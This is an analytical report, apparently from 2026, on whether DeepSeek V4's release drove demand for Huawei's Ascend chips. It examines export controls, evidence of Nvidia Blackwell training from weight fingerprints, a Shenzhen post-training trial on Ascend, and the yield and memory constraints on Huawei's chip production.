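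V4 could have affected those early April orders even though it was not yet out. Companies may have bought chips because they expected customers to want V4. It is unlikely that V4's performance had convinced them Ascend chips were good enough, since outsiders had not yet been able to test the finished model. The buyers also had better evidence about the hardware than V4 could give them, because they had been trying out the 950PR themselves since January.

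He Hui, a semiconductor analyst at Omdia, told reporters that V4 showed "top Chinese AI models can now run on Chinese hardware". But Huawei's cloud division had already served DeepSeek's R1 on older Ascend chips in 2025, and that had not persuaded large private companies to buy many of Huawei's 910C chips.

The other explanations are the stalled H200, Beijing's purchasing guidance, the general growth in inference, and plans companies made before they knew much about V4. Each would produce different evidence.

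| Main cause | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| V4's release | Orders jump after 24 April, beyond what the same customers had already planned |
| Stalled H200 shipments | Companies cut or delay Ascend orders once they can get H200s |
| Beijing's guidance | Companies choose Ascend in China but Nvidia for their data centres abroad |
| Growth in inference | Orders rise for every usable chip, including companies' own designs |
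| Earlier plans | Orders in April and May roughly match budgets from the winter |

Huawei has not published its chip orders by customer and week, which would largely show how much V4's release added to demand. Outside evidence points mostly to causes that predate the release.

ByteDance's December plan, made four months before V4, was large enough to account for all the growth in Huawei's forecast. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to grow by $4.5 billion in 2026. ByteDance had bought almost no Ascend chips in 2025 and planned to spend $5.6 billion on them. However, the plan came from unnamed sources, and ByteDance may have changed it. Huawei's other customers may also have bought less than in 2025.

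In December 2025 TrendForce projected that China's market for high-end AI chips would grow by more than 60% in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Huawei's forecast also amounts to 60% growth. If TrendForce's projection was right and referred to revenue, Huawei could reach $12 billion without gaining market share.

Broader spending plans also grew. The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion* reported that ByteDance had raised its 2026 AI infrastructure budget from 160 billion yuan to more than 200 billion (about $30 billion), partly because memory had become more expensive. In late May, the company was considering total capital spending of up to $70 billion, more than double the previous year's, according to Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026). DeepSeek V4 can hardly explain budgets of this size, especially at a competitor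 that runs its own popular AI application. Reuters had attributed the surge in inference in March to Chinese companies' shift from developing models to using them, and to the rapid spread of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent.

The whole Chinese chip industry benefited too. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported TrendForce's June forecast that Chinese chip suppliers would take 56% of the country's AI server market in 2026, up from 46% in 2025. The share of chips that internet companies design for themselves would rise from 20% to 23%, and foreign suppliers' share would fall from 34% to 21%. An effect confined to Huawei would not explain the expected gain for companies' own designs. A general move away from Nvidia fits better, though V4 also ran on several other Chinese chips and may have helped their makers.

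The effect of the stalled H200 sales is harder to separate from that of Beijing's guidance, because the guidance helped stall them. Purchases for data centres abroad would help show whether companies preferred Ascend, since Beijing allowed them to use Nvidia chips there. ByteDance was planning a $25 billion project in Thailand and a $1.2 billion data centre in Finland. If it chose Ascend for sites like these, that would suggest it had come to prefer the chips or at least found them competitive. Policy and scarcity would be likelier reasons if it used Ascend only in China.

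Sales figures for 2026 will not measure V4's effect either, because Huawei could not make enough chips to meet demand. The investment bank JP Morgan estimated that an Ascend chip took about eight months to manufacture. On that estimate, a chip that SMIC started on the day of V4's release would have been ready in late December. V4 could therefore do little to increase the number of chips Huawei sold in 2026. It could lengthen the queue of buyers, change who was in it and push up prices, though the reported 20% price increase came before the release.

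The best evidence that the release itself mattered is the new approaches that Reuters reported on 29 April. They came within days of the release and included smaller cloud and chip-rental companies that were not in the earlier reports. These companies had a clear reason to react to V4, since their customers could now ask for a specific model that the companies had no capacity to serve. V4 probably increased demand for the 950PR and led some companies to order sooner. But the companies with the largest known plans already wanted the chip and had few alternatives.

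### Later figures on Huawei's sales

In late July, China Money Network's *Huawei Chip Revenue Surges Despite American Export Controls* (2026) still put the forecast at about $12 billion. Huawei published its half-year results a month later. Revenue for the whole company grew by 9.55% to 467.8 billion yuan (about $69.6 billion), according to Xinhua's *Huawei's H1 revenue up 9.55 pct amid rising R&D spending* (2026). This total is little help in checking the forecast because it also includes phones, telecommunications equipment and driving systems for cars.

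Huawei's inventories grew by 42% in six months, to 277.5 billion yuan, which 周 and 吴 (2026), in *华为2026年上半年钱花哪了？*, interpret as deliberate stockpiling to protect the company's supplies. The growth is also weak evidence that Huawei planned to ship most of its new AI chips in the second half of the year, since it would then be expected to build up stock in the first. But the figure covers all of Huawei's products and components, so it doesn't show how much of the increase was for Ascend.

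By September Huawei had raised the price of the 950DT by 60% and told customers that components were scarce, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Higher prices could lift revenue above the forecast even if Huawei delivered fewer chips than planned, so revenue of $12 billion would not prove that it had shipped 750,000 950PRs.

Huawei's rotating chairman, David Wang, said in a speech on 17 September that the company had shipped more than 1,000 supernodes to over 370 customers, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). This was the closest Huawei came to publishing sales figures. A year earlier it had counted more than 300 supernodes and just over 20 customers. The average therefore fell from about 15 supernodes per customer to fewer than three, so most of the new customers must have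 bought only one or a few. Wang did not say how many chips the machines contained or which generation they were. If the 700 or so new supernodes had 384 chips each, they would hold about 270,000 chips, but supernodes vary in size and Huawei also sells Ascend chips in other forms.

Around the end of September, Eric Xu said that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in the Chinese market, according to 界面新闻's *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达，中国芯片自主化是必然之路* (2026). The claim rests on Huawei's own data, and the company acknowledged that Nvidia's share was hard to measure, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). The claim is plausible because Nvidia had told investors that it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data centre market. But Ascend could have a larger share than Nvidia with sales well above or well below $12 billion.

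## The May 2026 argument that V4 proved Huawei's case

Commentators who saw V4 as proof of Huawei's rise reasoned roughly as follows:

1. V4 competes with the leading models at coding and on very long texts.
2. V4 runs on Huawei's Ascend chips.
3. Chinese hardware can therefore support competitive frontier models.
4. Chinese companies will therefore buy it.

Few of them spelled out every step, and many wrote in the last week of April, just after the release. In May, Huawei's $12 billion forecast and remarks by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, brought the argument to a wider audience.

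### Who made the argument

The Information had reached the main conclusion in early April, before outsiders could test V4. It wrote that the release would be "a milestone in China's yearslong quest for semiconductor self-sufficiency" because the model could run on Huawei's latest chips. This reasoning did not depend on how well V4 would score.

Chinese state media mostly kept to what DeepSeek and Huawei had announced. On release day, CGTN's *DeepSeek unveils new AI model adapted for Huawei chips* (2026) reported that observers saw V4's support for Chinese chips as a challenge to Nvidia's dominance. China Daily wrote that the use of domestic chips was moving from experiments towards practical deployment. The Hangzhou government's website, EHangzhou, carried the same story under a headline calling V4 a "symbolic break" from Nvidia.

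Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, went further and presented V4's long delay as a strategic choice, saying DeepSeek had spent months tuning its software for Ascend instead of releasing models quickly. It also cited analysts who said that companies had begun to deploy language models "trained and run entirely on local compute", though this referred to the industry in general. The Edge Singapore's copy of Bloomberg's *DeepSeek V4 delay shows shift to China chips, says CCTV account* (2026) is dated 25 May, but it describes the release as a few days old, so the article probably dates from late April.

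Some analysts outside China were just as impressed. The semiconductor research firm TechInsights (2026) wrote of "GPT-5-class performance" at low cost on Huawei chips "that weren't supposed to work". Capacity wrote that no frontier model had validated Ascend at scale before V4, although Huawei had already served DeepSeek's R1 to many users in 2025.

In May, Tom's Hardware argued that V4's mixture-of-experts design suited the 950PR, which is better at inference than at training. Both Tom's Hardware and The Deep Dive reported that V4 had up to one trillion parameters, but V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion. The Deep Dive said the world's AI chip market was splitting into two ecosystems, one built on Nvidia and the other on Ascend.

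Index.vn, a Vietnamese site, made the boldest version of the argument in early May, claiming that China had built a closed AI ecosystem free of Nvidia chips and US technology. This was wrong because V4 ran on Nvidia chips from the first day, and DeepSeek had written at least some of its training code for them.

*Part 2* from the newsletter AI Proem makes a narrower case that is easier to defend. It argues that V4 was valuable to Huawei as a "reference workload", a leading model that many customers want to run. Engineers who tune Ascend for V4 find and fix bottlenecks in Huawei's software, which makes the next model easier to run. Other Chinese developers can also study V4's design and adapt their own models to the same chips. *Part 2* denies that V4 proved Huawei could replace Nvidia for frontier training or that CANN had caught up with CUDA. Its case is mainly a prediction about how Huawei's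 software would improve, so V4's scores at launch could not confirm or refute it.

### Huang's statements

In April, shortly before the release, Huang told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek came out on Huawei first. He worried that models developers tune for particular hardware run worse on other chips. If the world's open models ran best on Chinese chips, customers in the Middle East and the global south would have a reason to buy those chips instead of American ones.

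V4 only partly fits this scenario. DeepSeek had given Huawei early access, but the model also worked well on Nvidia's chips on release day, and there was no public evidence that it ran best on Huawei's.

Huang made his best-known remark in an interview with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation. "In China, we have now dropped to zero," he said of Nvidia's market share, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*. He added that giving up such a large market made little strategic sense and that US policy had "already largely backfired". Later in May he told CNBC that Nvidia had "largely conceded that market" to Huawei. eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026) links this remark to his complaint that export controls had pushed Chinese companies towards domestic suppliers.

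These statements are good evidence that Nvidia was selling almost nothing directly to China, but they do little to show V4's influence, because Nvidia had already given its share as zero in November 2025, five months before V4's release. The figure also leaves out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies already owned, rented abroad or bought from smugglers. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China.

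Huang also had a commercial interest in the argument, since he wanted Washington to let Nvidia compete in China. In the April interview he said Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips in its record year, which would mean that blocking Nvidia's sales achieved little. IDC counted about 812,000 for 2025. Nvidia was also doing well without China, as its quarterly revenue had grown by 85% to $81.62 billion, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia says it has ‘largely conceded’ China’s AI chip market to Huawei*.

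### What benchmark scores can show about a chip

Supporters and sceptics largely agreed on how capable V4 was. TechInsights and CAISI both put it in the same class as GPT-5, and CAISI described this as a lag of about eight months. Whether V4 was "competitive" depended on whether a commentator compared it with the best model available or with what most customers needed. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that two other Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, performed about as well on most public tests. V4 was unusual because it was adapted early to Huawei's chips.

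V4's benchmark scores are weak evidence about Huawei's Ascend chips, though commentators have used them that way. A finished model is a fixed set of weights, so any chip that does the arithmetic correctly should produce nearly the same next-token probabilities for a given prompt, and therefore nearly the same benchmark score. A slower chip just takes longer.

Small differences remain because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order. For example, a common 16-bit format can't store odd numbers just above 2,048. A chip that starts at 2,048 and adds 1 twice gets 2,048, because it rounds each result back down. If it adds the two 1s first, it gets 2,050. When two next tokens are almost equally likely, such a difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then diverge. Over hundreds of test questions, these changes should help about as often as they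 hurt.

CAISI's evaluation is consistent with this. It used two generations of Nvidia chips, the H200 and the B200, and its GPQA-Diamond score matched DeepSeek's own.

Number formats can affect V4's scores more than rounding order does. On Huawei's older 910C, for instance, a poor conversion of V4's eight-bit numbers could lower the model's scores. An accuracy test on Ascend would therefore be a useful check of Huawei's software, but passing it would only show that the chip runs V4 correctly. A buyer needs other measurements to judge how well the chip runs V4.

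| Measurement | What it shows about Ascend as a chip for serving V4 |
|---|---|
| Benchmark score on Ascend | Whether the chip and its software run V4 correctly |
| Tokens per second for each user | Whether responses are fast enough |
| Tokens per second for each chip, with many users | How many chips a service needs |
| Cost and energy per token | Whether the service can compete on price |
| Failures per month | How much spare capacity it needs |

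V4's coding scores are still relevant to Huawei's customers because they show how good a model a cloud company can sell if Ascend runs V4 properly. But they would be evidence that Ascend can train such a model only if DeepSeek had established that it trained V4 on Ascend chips, because V4-Pro's weights would have scored 93.5 on LiveCodeBench whether DeepSeek trained them on Nvidia or Ascend chips.

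V4's score for finding information in a million tokens depends on its weights, as its coding scores do. The design that makes such long texts practical to process is more relevant to Huawei, because it reduces the memory and computation a chip has to supply.

This benefit also applies mostly to inference. During decode, the chip reads the cache for every token it generates, whereas in pre-training it processes the whole text at once. The design helps Huawei meet a minimum standard of service, but it doesn't necessarily bring Huawei closer to Nvidia, whose chips gain about as much from it.

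### The chips that trained V4

The sceptics' most important objection was that DeepSeek had not said which chips trained V4. McGuire noted that DeepSeek had named its training hardware in its V3 report but not in its V4 report. He also cited US officials' claim that DeepSeek had trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, a generation that the United States bans from sale to China. Reuters had reported this claim from an unnamed official but could not find out how the official knew. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*, however, reports that several sources pointed to a mix of Nvidia's older H800 and Huawei's 910C.

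Better evidence came in November. A model's weights can contain traces of the chips that trained it, which its scores do not. Before training, software sets the weights to random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. The exact numbers also depend on the hardware, including the number of processor cores on the chip. Training changes the weights, but traces of the original numbers survive.

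Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* describes a search through about six trillion combinations of seeds and hardware layouts for patterns that matched published weights. Both V4 models matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips. V4-Flash matched the B200 or B300, which have 148 cores, and V4-Pro matched the GB200 or GB300, which have 152. DeepSeek's earlier V3 matched the older Hopper generation, which includes the H800 that DeepSeek had said it used.

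Chance is a very unlikely explanation. With so many combinations, the best accidental match should reach about eight standard deviations above normal variation, while the strongest evidence for each of the six Blackwell models in the study reached at least 49. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. For V4-Flash, the researchers reproduced the match on a physical Blackwell chip.

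The pattern identifies only the hardware that created the starting weights. DeepSeek could have moved the model to other chips afterwards but would have had little reason to. Unemployment Labs estimates that, if the same chips did the pre-training, V4-Flash needed about 1,000 to 1,500 of them and V4-Pro about 2,000 to 2,500. The analysis cannot show where the chips were or how DeepSeek got access to them. It also does not rule out that Ascend chips helped with post-training, as Huawei's statement suggested.

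This is strong evidence against the claim that V4 was a frontier model trained on Chinese hardware. It also agrees with the Financial Times report of 1 May that DeepSeek had trained V4 mostly on Nvidia chips. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, later told investors that training on more domestic chips was a major priority. The company therefore still saw this as unfinished work.

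### Slower chips, limited supply and the importance of inference

Sceptics also argued that Huawei's chips were much slower than Nvidia's. An earlier Council on Foreign Relations analysis estimated that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and that the gap would grow to 17 times by 2027. It also predicted that Huawei's 2026 chip would be less powerful than the company's best existing one. The 950PR's memory is slower than the 910C's, but the 950PR supports V4's compact number formats, which makes it better suited to this model than a general comparison suggests.

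Huawei trails Nvidia by more in training than in inference. Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 chip has about twice the memory capacity and bandwidth of Huawei's 950DT. The GB300 does the work of roughly three to five Ascend chips in inference and eight to ten in frontier training, which needs more arithmetic and more coordination between chips. But the 950DT needs about as much energy per generated token as the GB300.

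Cunningham's estimates also give an idea of what V4 would have required of Huawei. A training run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs would take 50,000 of the 950DT chips about 49 days, compared with five days for the same number of GB300s. V4-Pro's pre-training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, or 40% as much:

0.4 × 49 days ≈ 20 days on 50,000 chips, or about 100 days on 10,000

On paper, then, Huawei's chips are fast enough to train a model of V4's size in a reasonable time. But in April 2026, the 950DT was not due until the fourth quarter, and DeepSeek had failed to complete a major training run on the older chips in 2025. In June, Feng (2026) still wrote in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded at inference but were struggling with training.

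Huawei's defenders could reply that most buyers do not need to train a frontier model. V4's weights are free to download, so a bank or cloud company only has to run them. AI Proem argues that models enter real products through inference, so Ascend only has to handle the work Chinese companies do at an acceptable speed and price, not match Nvidia chip for chip. This is a good reply to sceptics who judge Huawei only by training.

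The argument leaves out the chip shortage, which also affected inference. McGuire stressed that DeepSeek itself said it lacked the capacity to serve V4-Pro widely. He concluded that the model was too scarce to deploy at scale and more expensive than its Chinese rivals. The price comparison was out of date within days, because DeepSeek cut V4-Pro's price by 75%. The shortage lasted longer, and limits on chipmaking equipment and memory made it hard for Huawei to resolve quickly.

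Inference and training are also less separate than the reply assumes. Cunningham estimates that the final training run may use a fifth or less of the computing power needed to develop a model. Developers use the rest for experiments, smaller trial models, evaluation and post-training. Some of this work is inference, which Ascend chips can do, freeing Nvidia chips for other work. But if a developer still needs Nvidia chips for its experiments and main training run, the quality of its next model depends on them, even if it serves all its users on Ascend.

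Chinese companies bought Huawei's chips mostly for reasons other than V4. The largest known purchase plans came before V4's release, and Nvidia's best permitted chips were unavailable. Tom's Hardware attributed the demand largely to V4, but in the same article it explained Huawei's commercial momentum by "the simple absence of alternatives".

V4's wide compatibility also limited how much it could help Huawei in particular. Cambricon, Hygon and Moore Threads had the model running on their chips on release day too, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026). A customer who wanted to run V4 on a Chinese chip could, at least in principle, choose among several suppliers.

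### Two lessons for export controls

Critics and supporters of US export controls both used V4 as evidence. Huang and other critics argued that the controls had built up a rival. Chinese developers who could not buy Nvidia's chips adapted their models to Huawei's, and Huawei gained the customers and experience it needed to improve. The newsletter Eye on China wrote that V4 and other developments raised an "uncomfortable question" about how effective the controls had been. In June, Castro (2026) argued in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* that Washington should not respond to Chinese purchases of Nvidia chips by tightening its rules further. Castro is president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose supporters include corporations.

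McGuire concluded the opposite, that the controls were working, because V4 trailed the American frontier by about seven months, used American technology and was in short supply. He wanted Washington to close the remaining loopholes and predicted that this could extend the American lead to years.

Each side had a problem with its evidence. If DeepSeek trained V4 on Blackwell chips, as McGuire believed, the controls had failed to keep some of Nvidia's best hardware from a leading Chinese developer. V4 would then show what China could do with restricted chips, and only indirectly what it could do without them. Training on Blackwell would also weaken the critics' case that V4 proved China had a complete alternative, because DeepSeek had apparently still relied on Nvidia for the most demanding part of the work.

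Nvidia lost the Chinese market because of Beijing's decisions as well as the American export controls. Washington had approved H200 sales by early 2026, and Beijing then told companies to avoid using the chip in China. The newsletter AI Central points out that smuggling cases had already shown strong Chinese demand for Nvidia hardware, and argues that Beijing chose to direct this demand to domestic suppliers. Nvidia might therefore have sold fewer chips under a looser American policy than Huang suggested.

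The effect on Huawei also depends on the type of control. Restrictions on selling finished Nvidia chips give Huawei customers, while restrictions on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory make it harder for Huawei to serve them. V4's launch offered evidence of both effects, as companies sought Ascend chips that Huawei could not make fast enough. Someone could therefore consistently support relaxing the restrictions on Nvidia's sales while keeping those on equipment.

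Huang and Patel disagreed about whether selling chips to China would keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. Patel pointed out that American developers already run their models on several kinds of chip, and that sales of iPhones and Teslas had not stopped China from building successful competitors. Huang replied that switching chips is much harder than switching car brands. He compared chips to x86, the design behind most PC processors, and other long-lived computing standards, which customers rarely abandon because moving their software is so expensive.

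V4 supports part of each position. Adapting the model to Ascend delayed it by almost three months, according to AI Proem, so switching was difficult. But DeepSeek managed it, which weakens the idea that Nvidia sales would have tied Chinese developers to CUDA permanently. Still, a developer with plenty of Nvidia chips would have had less reason to accept the delay.

Their deeper disagreement was over how to weigh the near term against the long term. Patel argued that any additional computing power helps a developer train better models and run more copies of them. A lead of even a few months could matter if new models can find serious software vulnerabilities, because American companies could repair their systems first. Huang answered that China already had enough computing power for the dangers Patel described, and that the United States would lose more in the long run by giving up the Chinese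 chip market. Both could be right, Patel about the next few years and Huang about the next decade, and V4 could not settle which matters more.

The gap between American and Chinese models offers a rough test of the two lessons. It should have widened as the controls tightened if they were increasingly holding China back, and narrowed if they had mainly strengthened Chinese developers. V4 trailed by about as much as Chinese models had on average since 2023, which supports neither view. Other influences, such as investment and better algorithms, could also have hidden the effect of the controls.

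Another complication is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Jessica Brandt, also of the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that V4's abilities partly reflected improper access to American models, and she called for sanctions on companies that gain such access. If she is right, V4's scores partly reflected American models as well as Chinese hardware and research.

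Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* that by late November 2026, Washington and the American AI companies were trying to cut off smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation at the same time. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, which would be only slightly longer than the lag CAISI had measured for V4.

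## A training trial and a shortage of chips, from June 2026

On 5 June 2026, six weeks after V4's release, the Shenzhen government announced that researchers had used Huawei chips to train V4-Pro further. Feng reported in the South China Morning Post that Huawei had worked with the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute and the Shenzhen campus of Harbin Institute of Technology. The team used at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. The announcement did not name DeepSeek as a participant. Anyone can download V4-Pro's weights, so the team did not need DeepSeek's help to get the model.

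The government described the work as "full-parameter" post-training, meaning it could change all 1.6 trillion weights. Methods that need less computing power leave the original weights alone and train a small set of extra ones. Feng's article gives no speeds or test scores, but *SLAI T-Rex*, a July paper from the Loop Area Institute's training team, reports both. The paper covers the same model and the same type of chip, so it is probably the full account of the same project.

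### What the team trained and measured

The team wanted to make V4 better at operations research, the mathematics of scheduling, transport and allocating resources. A user describes such a problem in ordinary language, and the model has to turn it into equations or a program for a solver, which is software that finds the best solution.

Training had two stages. In continued pre-training, the model learned to predict text, as in ordinary pre-training, but from documents about operations research. Some of these were synthetic, and the team used a solver to check the problems in them. In fine-tuning, the model learned from 10,000 worked examples. The team developed the method on V4-Flash and then applied it to V4-Pro. These are V4-Flash's scores, in percent:

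| Test | As released | After fine-tuning only | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench4Opt, "Feasible" part | 60.5 | 65.9 | 71.2 |
| Bench4Opt, "ORGEval" part | 34.3 | 48.7 | 59.4 |
| Average of four tests | 60.5 | – | 71.8 |

V4-Pro's average rose from 70.2% to 77.3%. GPT-5.4 mini, which had no such training, averaged 67.8%. The gains are better evidence about the training data than about Huawei's chips, because the same data should have helped on Nvidia hardware too. But they suggest that the chips calculated the changes to the weights correctly, since serious errors would probably have made the model worse.

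The most useful measurement is utilisation, the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed that goes into the model's own calculations. The team reached 11.67% on V4-Pro with publicly available training code and 34.22% after optimisation, so the same chips trained the model almost three times as fast.

Before the team's improvements, communication between chips took 52% of the working time. Nearly half of that was spent combining partial results, and more than a third passing data between groups of chips that held different layers. Traffic between experts, which DeepSeek had worked hard to hide in V4's inference code, made up less than 15% of the communication time because the supernode's links are fast.

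The slowest calculation was the backward pass of V4's selective attention, which took 17% of the computing time. The chip's arithmetic units were active for less than a tenth of that, and most of the rest was spent moving scattered data. Huawei's earlier work on serving V4 could not have fixed this, because inference has no backward pass. The team built an AI agent to rewrite such code. This was harder for Ascend than for CUDA, because language models are trained on far fewer examples of Ascend code.

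Memory was the other problem. During training, the software keeps a precise copy of every weight and two running averages of its recent changes. If each takes four bytes, V4-Pro needs

1.6 trillion × 3 × 4 bytes = 19.2 TB

for these alone, compared with about 0.8 TB for the compressed weights in inference. The team kept some of this data in the servers' ordinary memory and loaded it in pieces, fetching the next piece while the chip updated the current one. It also rejected DualPipeV, a training schedule that builds on DeepSeek's own, because it would have needed too much memory on each chip.

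### Why pre-training is a harder test

Pre-training V4-Pro takes about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Tom's Hardware puts a supernode of 384 Ascend 910Cs at roughly 300 quadrillion operations per second, or 0.78 quadrillion per chip. At the team's best utilisation, 1,000 chips would need

9.7 × 10²⁴ / (1,000 × 0.78 × 10¹⁵ × 0.342) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 420 days

With the original code, training would have taken more than three years. Ten thousand chips could finish it in 42 days, but only if utilisation stayed at 34% and few chips failed. In practice, chips spend more time waiting for one another as their number grows. Epoch AI notes that frontier training takes tens of thousands of chips.

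The trial involved much less training. Even if each of the 10,000 fine-tuning examples were 10,000 tokens long, they would total 100 million tokens, compared with 33 trillion in V4-Pro's pre-training. The team also started from a finished model instead of random weights.

DeepSeek's own post-training was also more demanding. *DeepSeek-V4* describes reinforcement learning in which a cluster must alternate between generating answers and updating weights, while the Shenzhen team's two stages used only existing text.

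Tom's Hardware called the trial evidence that Chinese chips could now handle "a training-class workload", which is fair. The trial shows that by mid-2026 engineers could keep the backward pass of a very large model running on the 910C at reasonable efficiency. That is progress since DeepSeek's failed R2 runs, although the trial made a specialised adjustment to a major model, whereas DeepSeek had been trying to train one.

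Meituan, a Chinese food delivery company, made a bolder claim when it said it had trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Cunningham treats whether this is technically plausible as an open question to investigate. If the claim is true, Chinese chips, though not necessarily Huawei's, are already much further along in pre-training than the Shenzhen trial shows. DeepSeek's later plan to train V5, its next model, on Ascend would be a more direct test of Huawei's chips.

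### From wafer to finished chip

Huawei designs its chips but depends on other companies to make most of the parts. SMIC makes the 950's processor dies on its N+3 process, which fits about half as many transistors per square millimetre as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's 2026 chips.

A chip factory prints circuits onto a silicon wafer with light. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, which can print very fine lines in one exposure. Export controls keep these machines out of China, so SMIC uses older ones and prints the finest patterns in several exposures. Each extra exposure takes time and can introduce defects. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes eight months to make, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC.

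The long cycle delays any response to demand, though it does not by itself limit how many chips SMIC makes in a month, because the factory works on many wafers at once.

Yield, the share of dies that work, has a more direct effect on output. If defects fall at random on the wafer, the chance that a die has none is

yield = e^(−A × D)

where *A* is the die's area and *D* the average number of defects per unit of area. Large dies therefore fail much more often. Epoch AI thinks this is why Huawei reduced the two processor dies in each chip from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to about 400 in the 950. The table shows the effect for an invented defect rate of 0.3 per square centimetre, ignoring the dies lost at the wafer's edge.

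| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of each processor die | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Dies that fit on a wafer | 106 | 177 |
| Yield | 14% | 30% |
| Working dies | 14 | 53 |
| Chips, at two dies each | 7 | 27 |

Smaller dies would give Huawei almost four times as many chips from the same wafer. The actual defect rate could be quite different, but the advantage of small dies grows as the rate rises.

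Working dies then go to packaging, where machines mount them and the memory on a base that connects them. In a 950DT, thousands of fine connections link the memory to the processor. If this step fails, Huawei can lose the package, good dies and scarce memory. Packaging will matter more in the next generations, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to get most of its planned speed increases from larger dies or more dies per package.

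### Memory as the main limit

Epoch AI identifies high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the main limit on Huawei's production. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues reached the same conclusion in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* in September 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of their analysis, Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC, enough for about 1.45 million 910C chips, which use two dies each. They expected SMIC to stop being the main bottleneck.

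Chinese companies had also stockpiled more than ten million foreign HBM stacks before the export ban of December 2024. Epoch AI expects these to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was only beginning to produce HBM. It was due to increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafer starts a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. Epoch AI assumes a memory wafer takes five months to end up in a finished AI chip, so much of this increase will reach customers only in 2027.

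Huawei's output in 2026 therefore depends on several kinds of memory. These are Epoch AI's median estimates:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Cheaper Chinese memory, not HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |
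| Total | 1.5 million | |

The total matches the number Huawei expected to ship, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Epoch AI cites. It is nearly double the estimate for 2025. But only 16% of the chips use Chinese-made HBM. All 1.5 million chips together have the arithmetic speed of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s in the same year.

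Epoch AI's total of 1.5 million may be too high. Eric Xu said around the end of September that only small numbers of the 950PR had reached the market and that Huawei was still testing supernodes with the 950DT, according to Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026). He expected the 950DT supernodes to ship in volume at the end of the year or early in 2027. Without any 950DTs, the total falls to 1.18 million, and even that would require Huawei to deliver most of the 950PRs in the last quarter.

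The 950PR doesn't use HBM, so its slow start also suggests that HBM is not the only constraint. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, told journalists on 29 September that phones and Ascend chips both needed China's advanced chipmaking capacity, which could not keep up with demand. He said capacity was tight but still enough for Huawei's phone shipments.

It is hard to judge how far SMIC limits Huawei. Tom's Hardware says SMIC aims to increase its production of 7- and 5-nanometre chips fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a current capacity of about 20,000. At the invented yield above, all the 950-series chips in Epoch AI's estimate would need only about 3,400 wafers a month. Even at a third of that yield, they would need about half of SMIC's current capacity. HBM therefore looks like the tighter limit for the 950DT and the 910C. For the 950PR, the long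 production cycle and competition for SMIC's wafers are more likely explanations for the shortage.

### How Huawei sells imperfect chips and memory

Huawei sorts its parts by quality to get more products out of this limited supply. A processor die contains many copies of the same core. If a defect ruins one, Huawei can switch that core off and sell the chip as a slower model instead of throwing it away. Weaker memory can go into a cheaper version.

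The practice Shan and Patel describe may explain why published figures for the 950PR disagree. The lower four-bit speed that Architects' Tech Alliance gives could be for a version with some cores switched off. The lowest memory size in Cunningham's range, 112 GB, is seven eighths of the full 128 GB, which is what a chip would have if one of eight equal memory modules were missing.

The 950DT comes with either 144 GB or 96 GB of memory, both at 4 TB per second. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will ship the 96 GB version in 2026. The Chinese HBM in its estimate would be enough for 240,000 chips with 96 GB or 160,000 with 144 GB. Huawei can sell more chips by shipping the smaller version, but customers need more of them for a large model. V4-Pro's weights alone require nine 96 GB chips or six 144 GB chips.

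Sorting the chips into versions also makes them harder to use together. If engineers divide a model equally among different versions, each share has to fit on the chip with the least memory, and the faster chips have to wait for the slowest. A count of "950s" is therefore a poor measure of computing power unless it distinguishes the versions.

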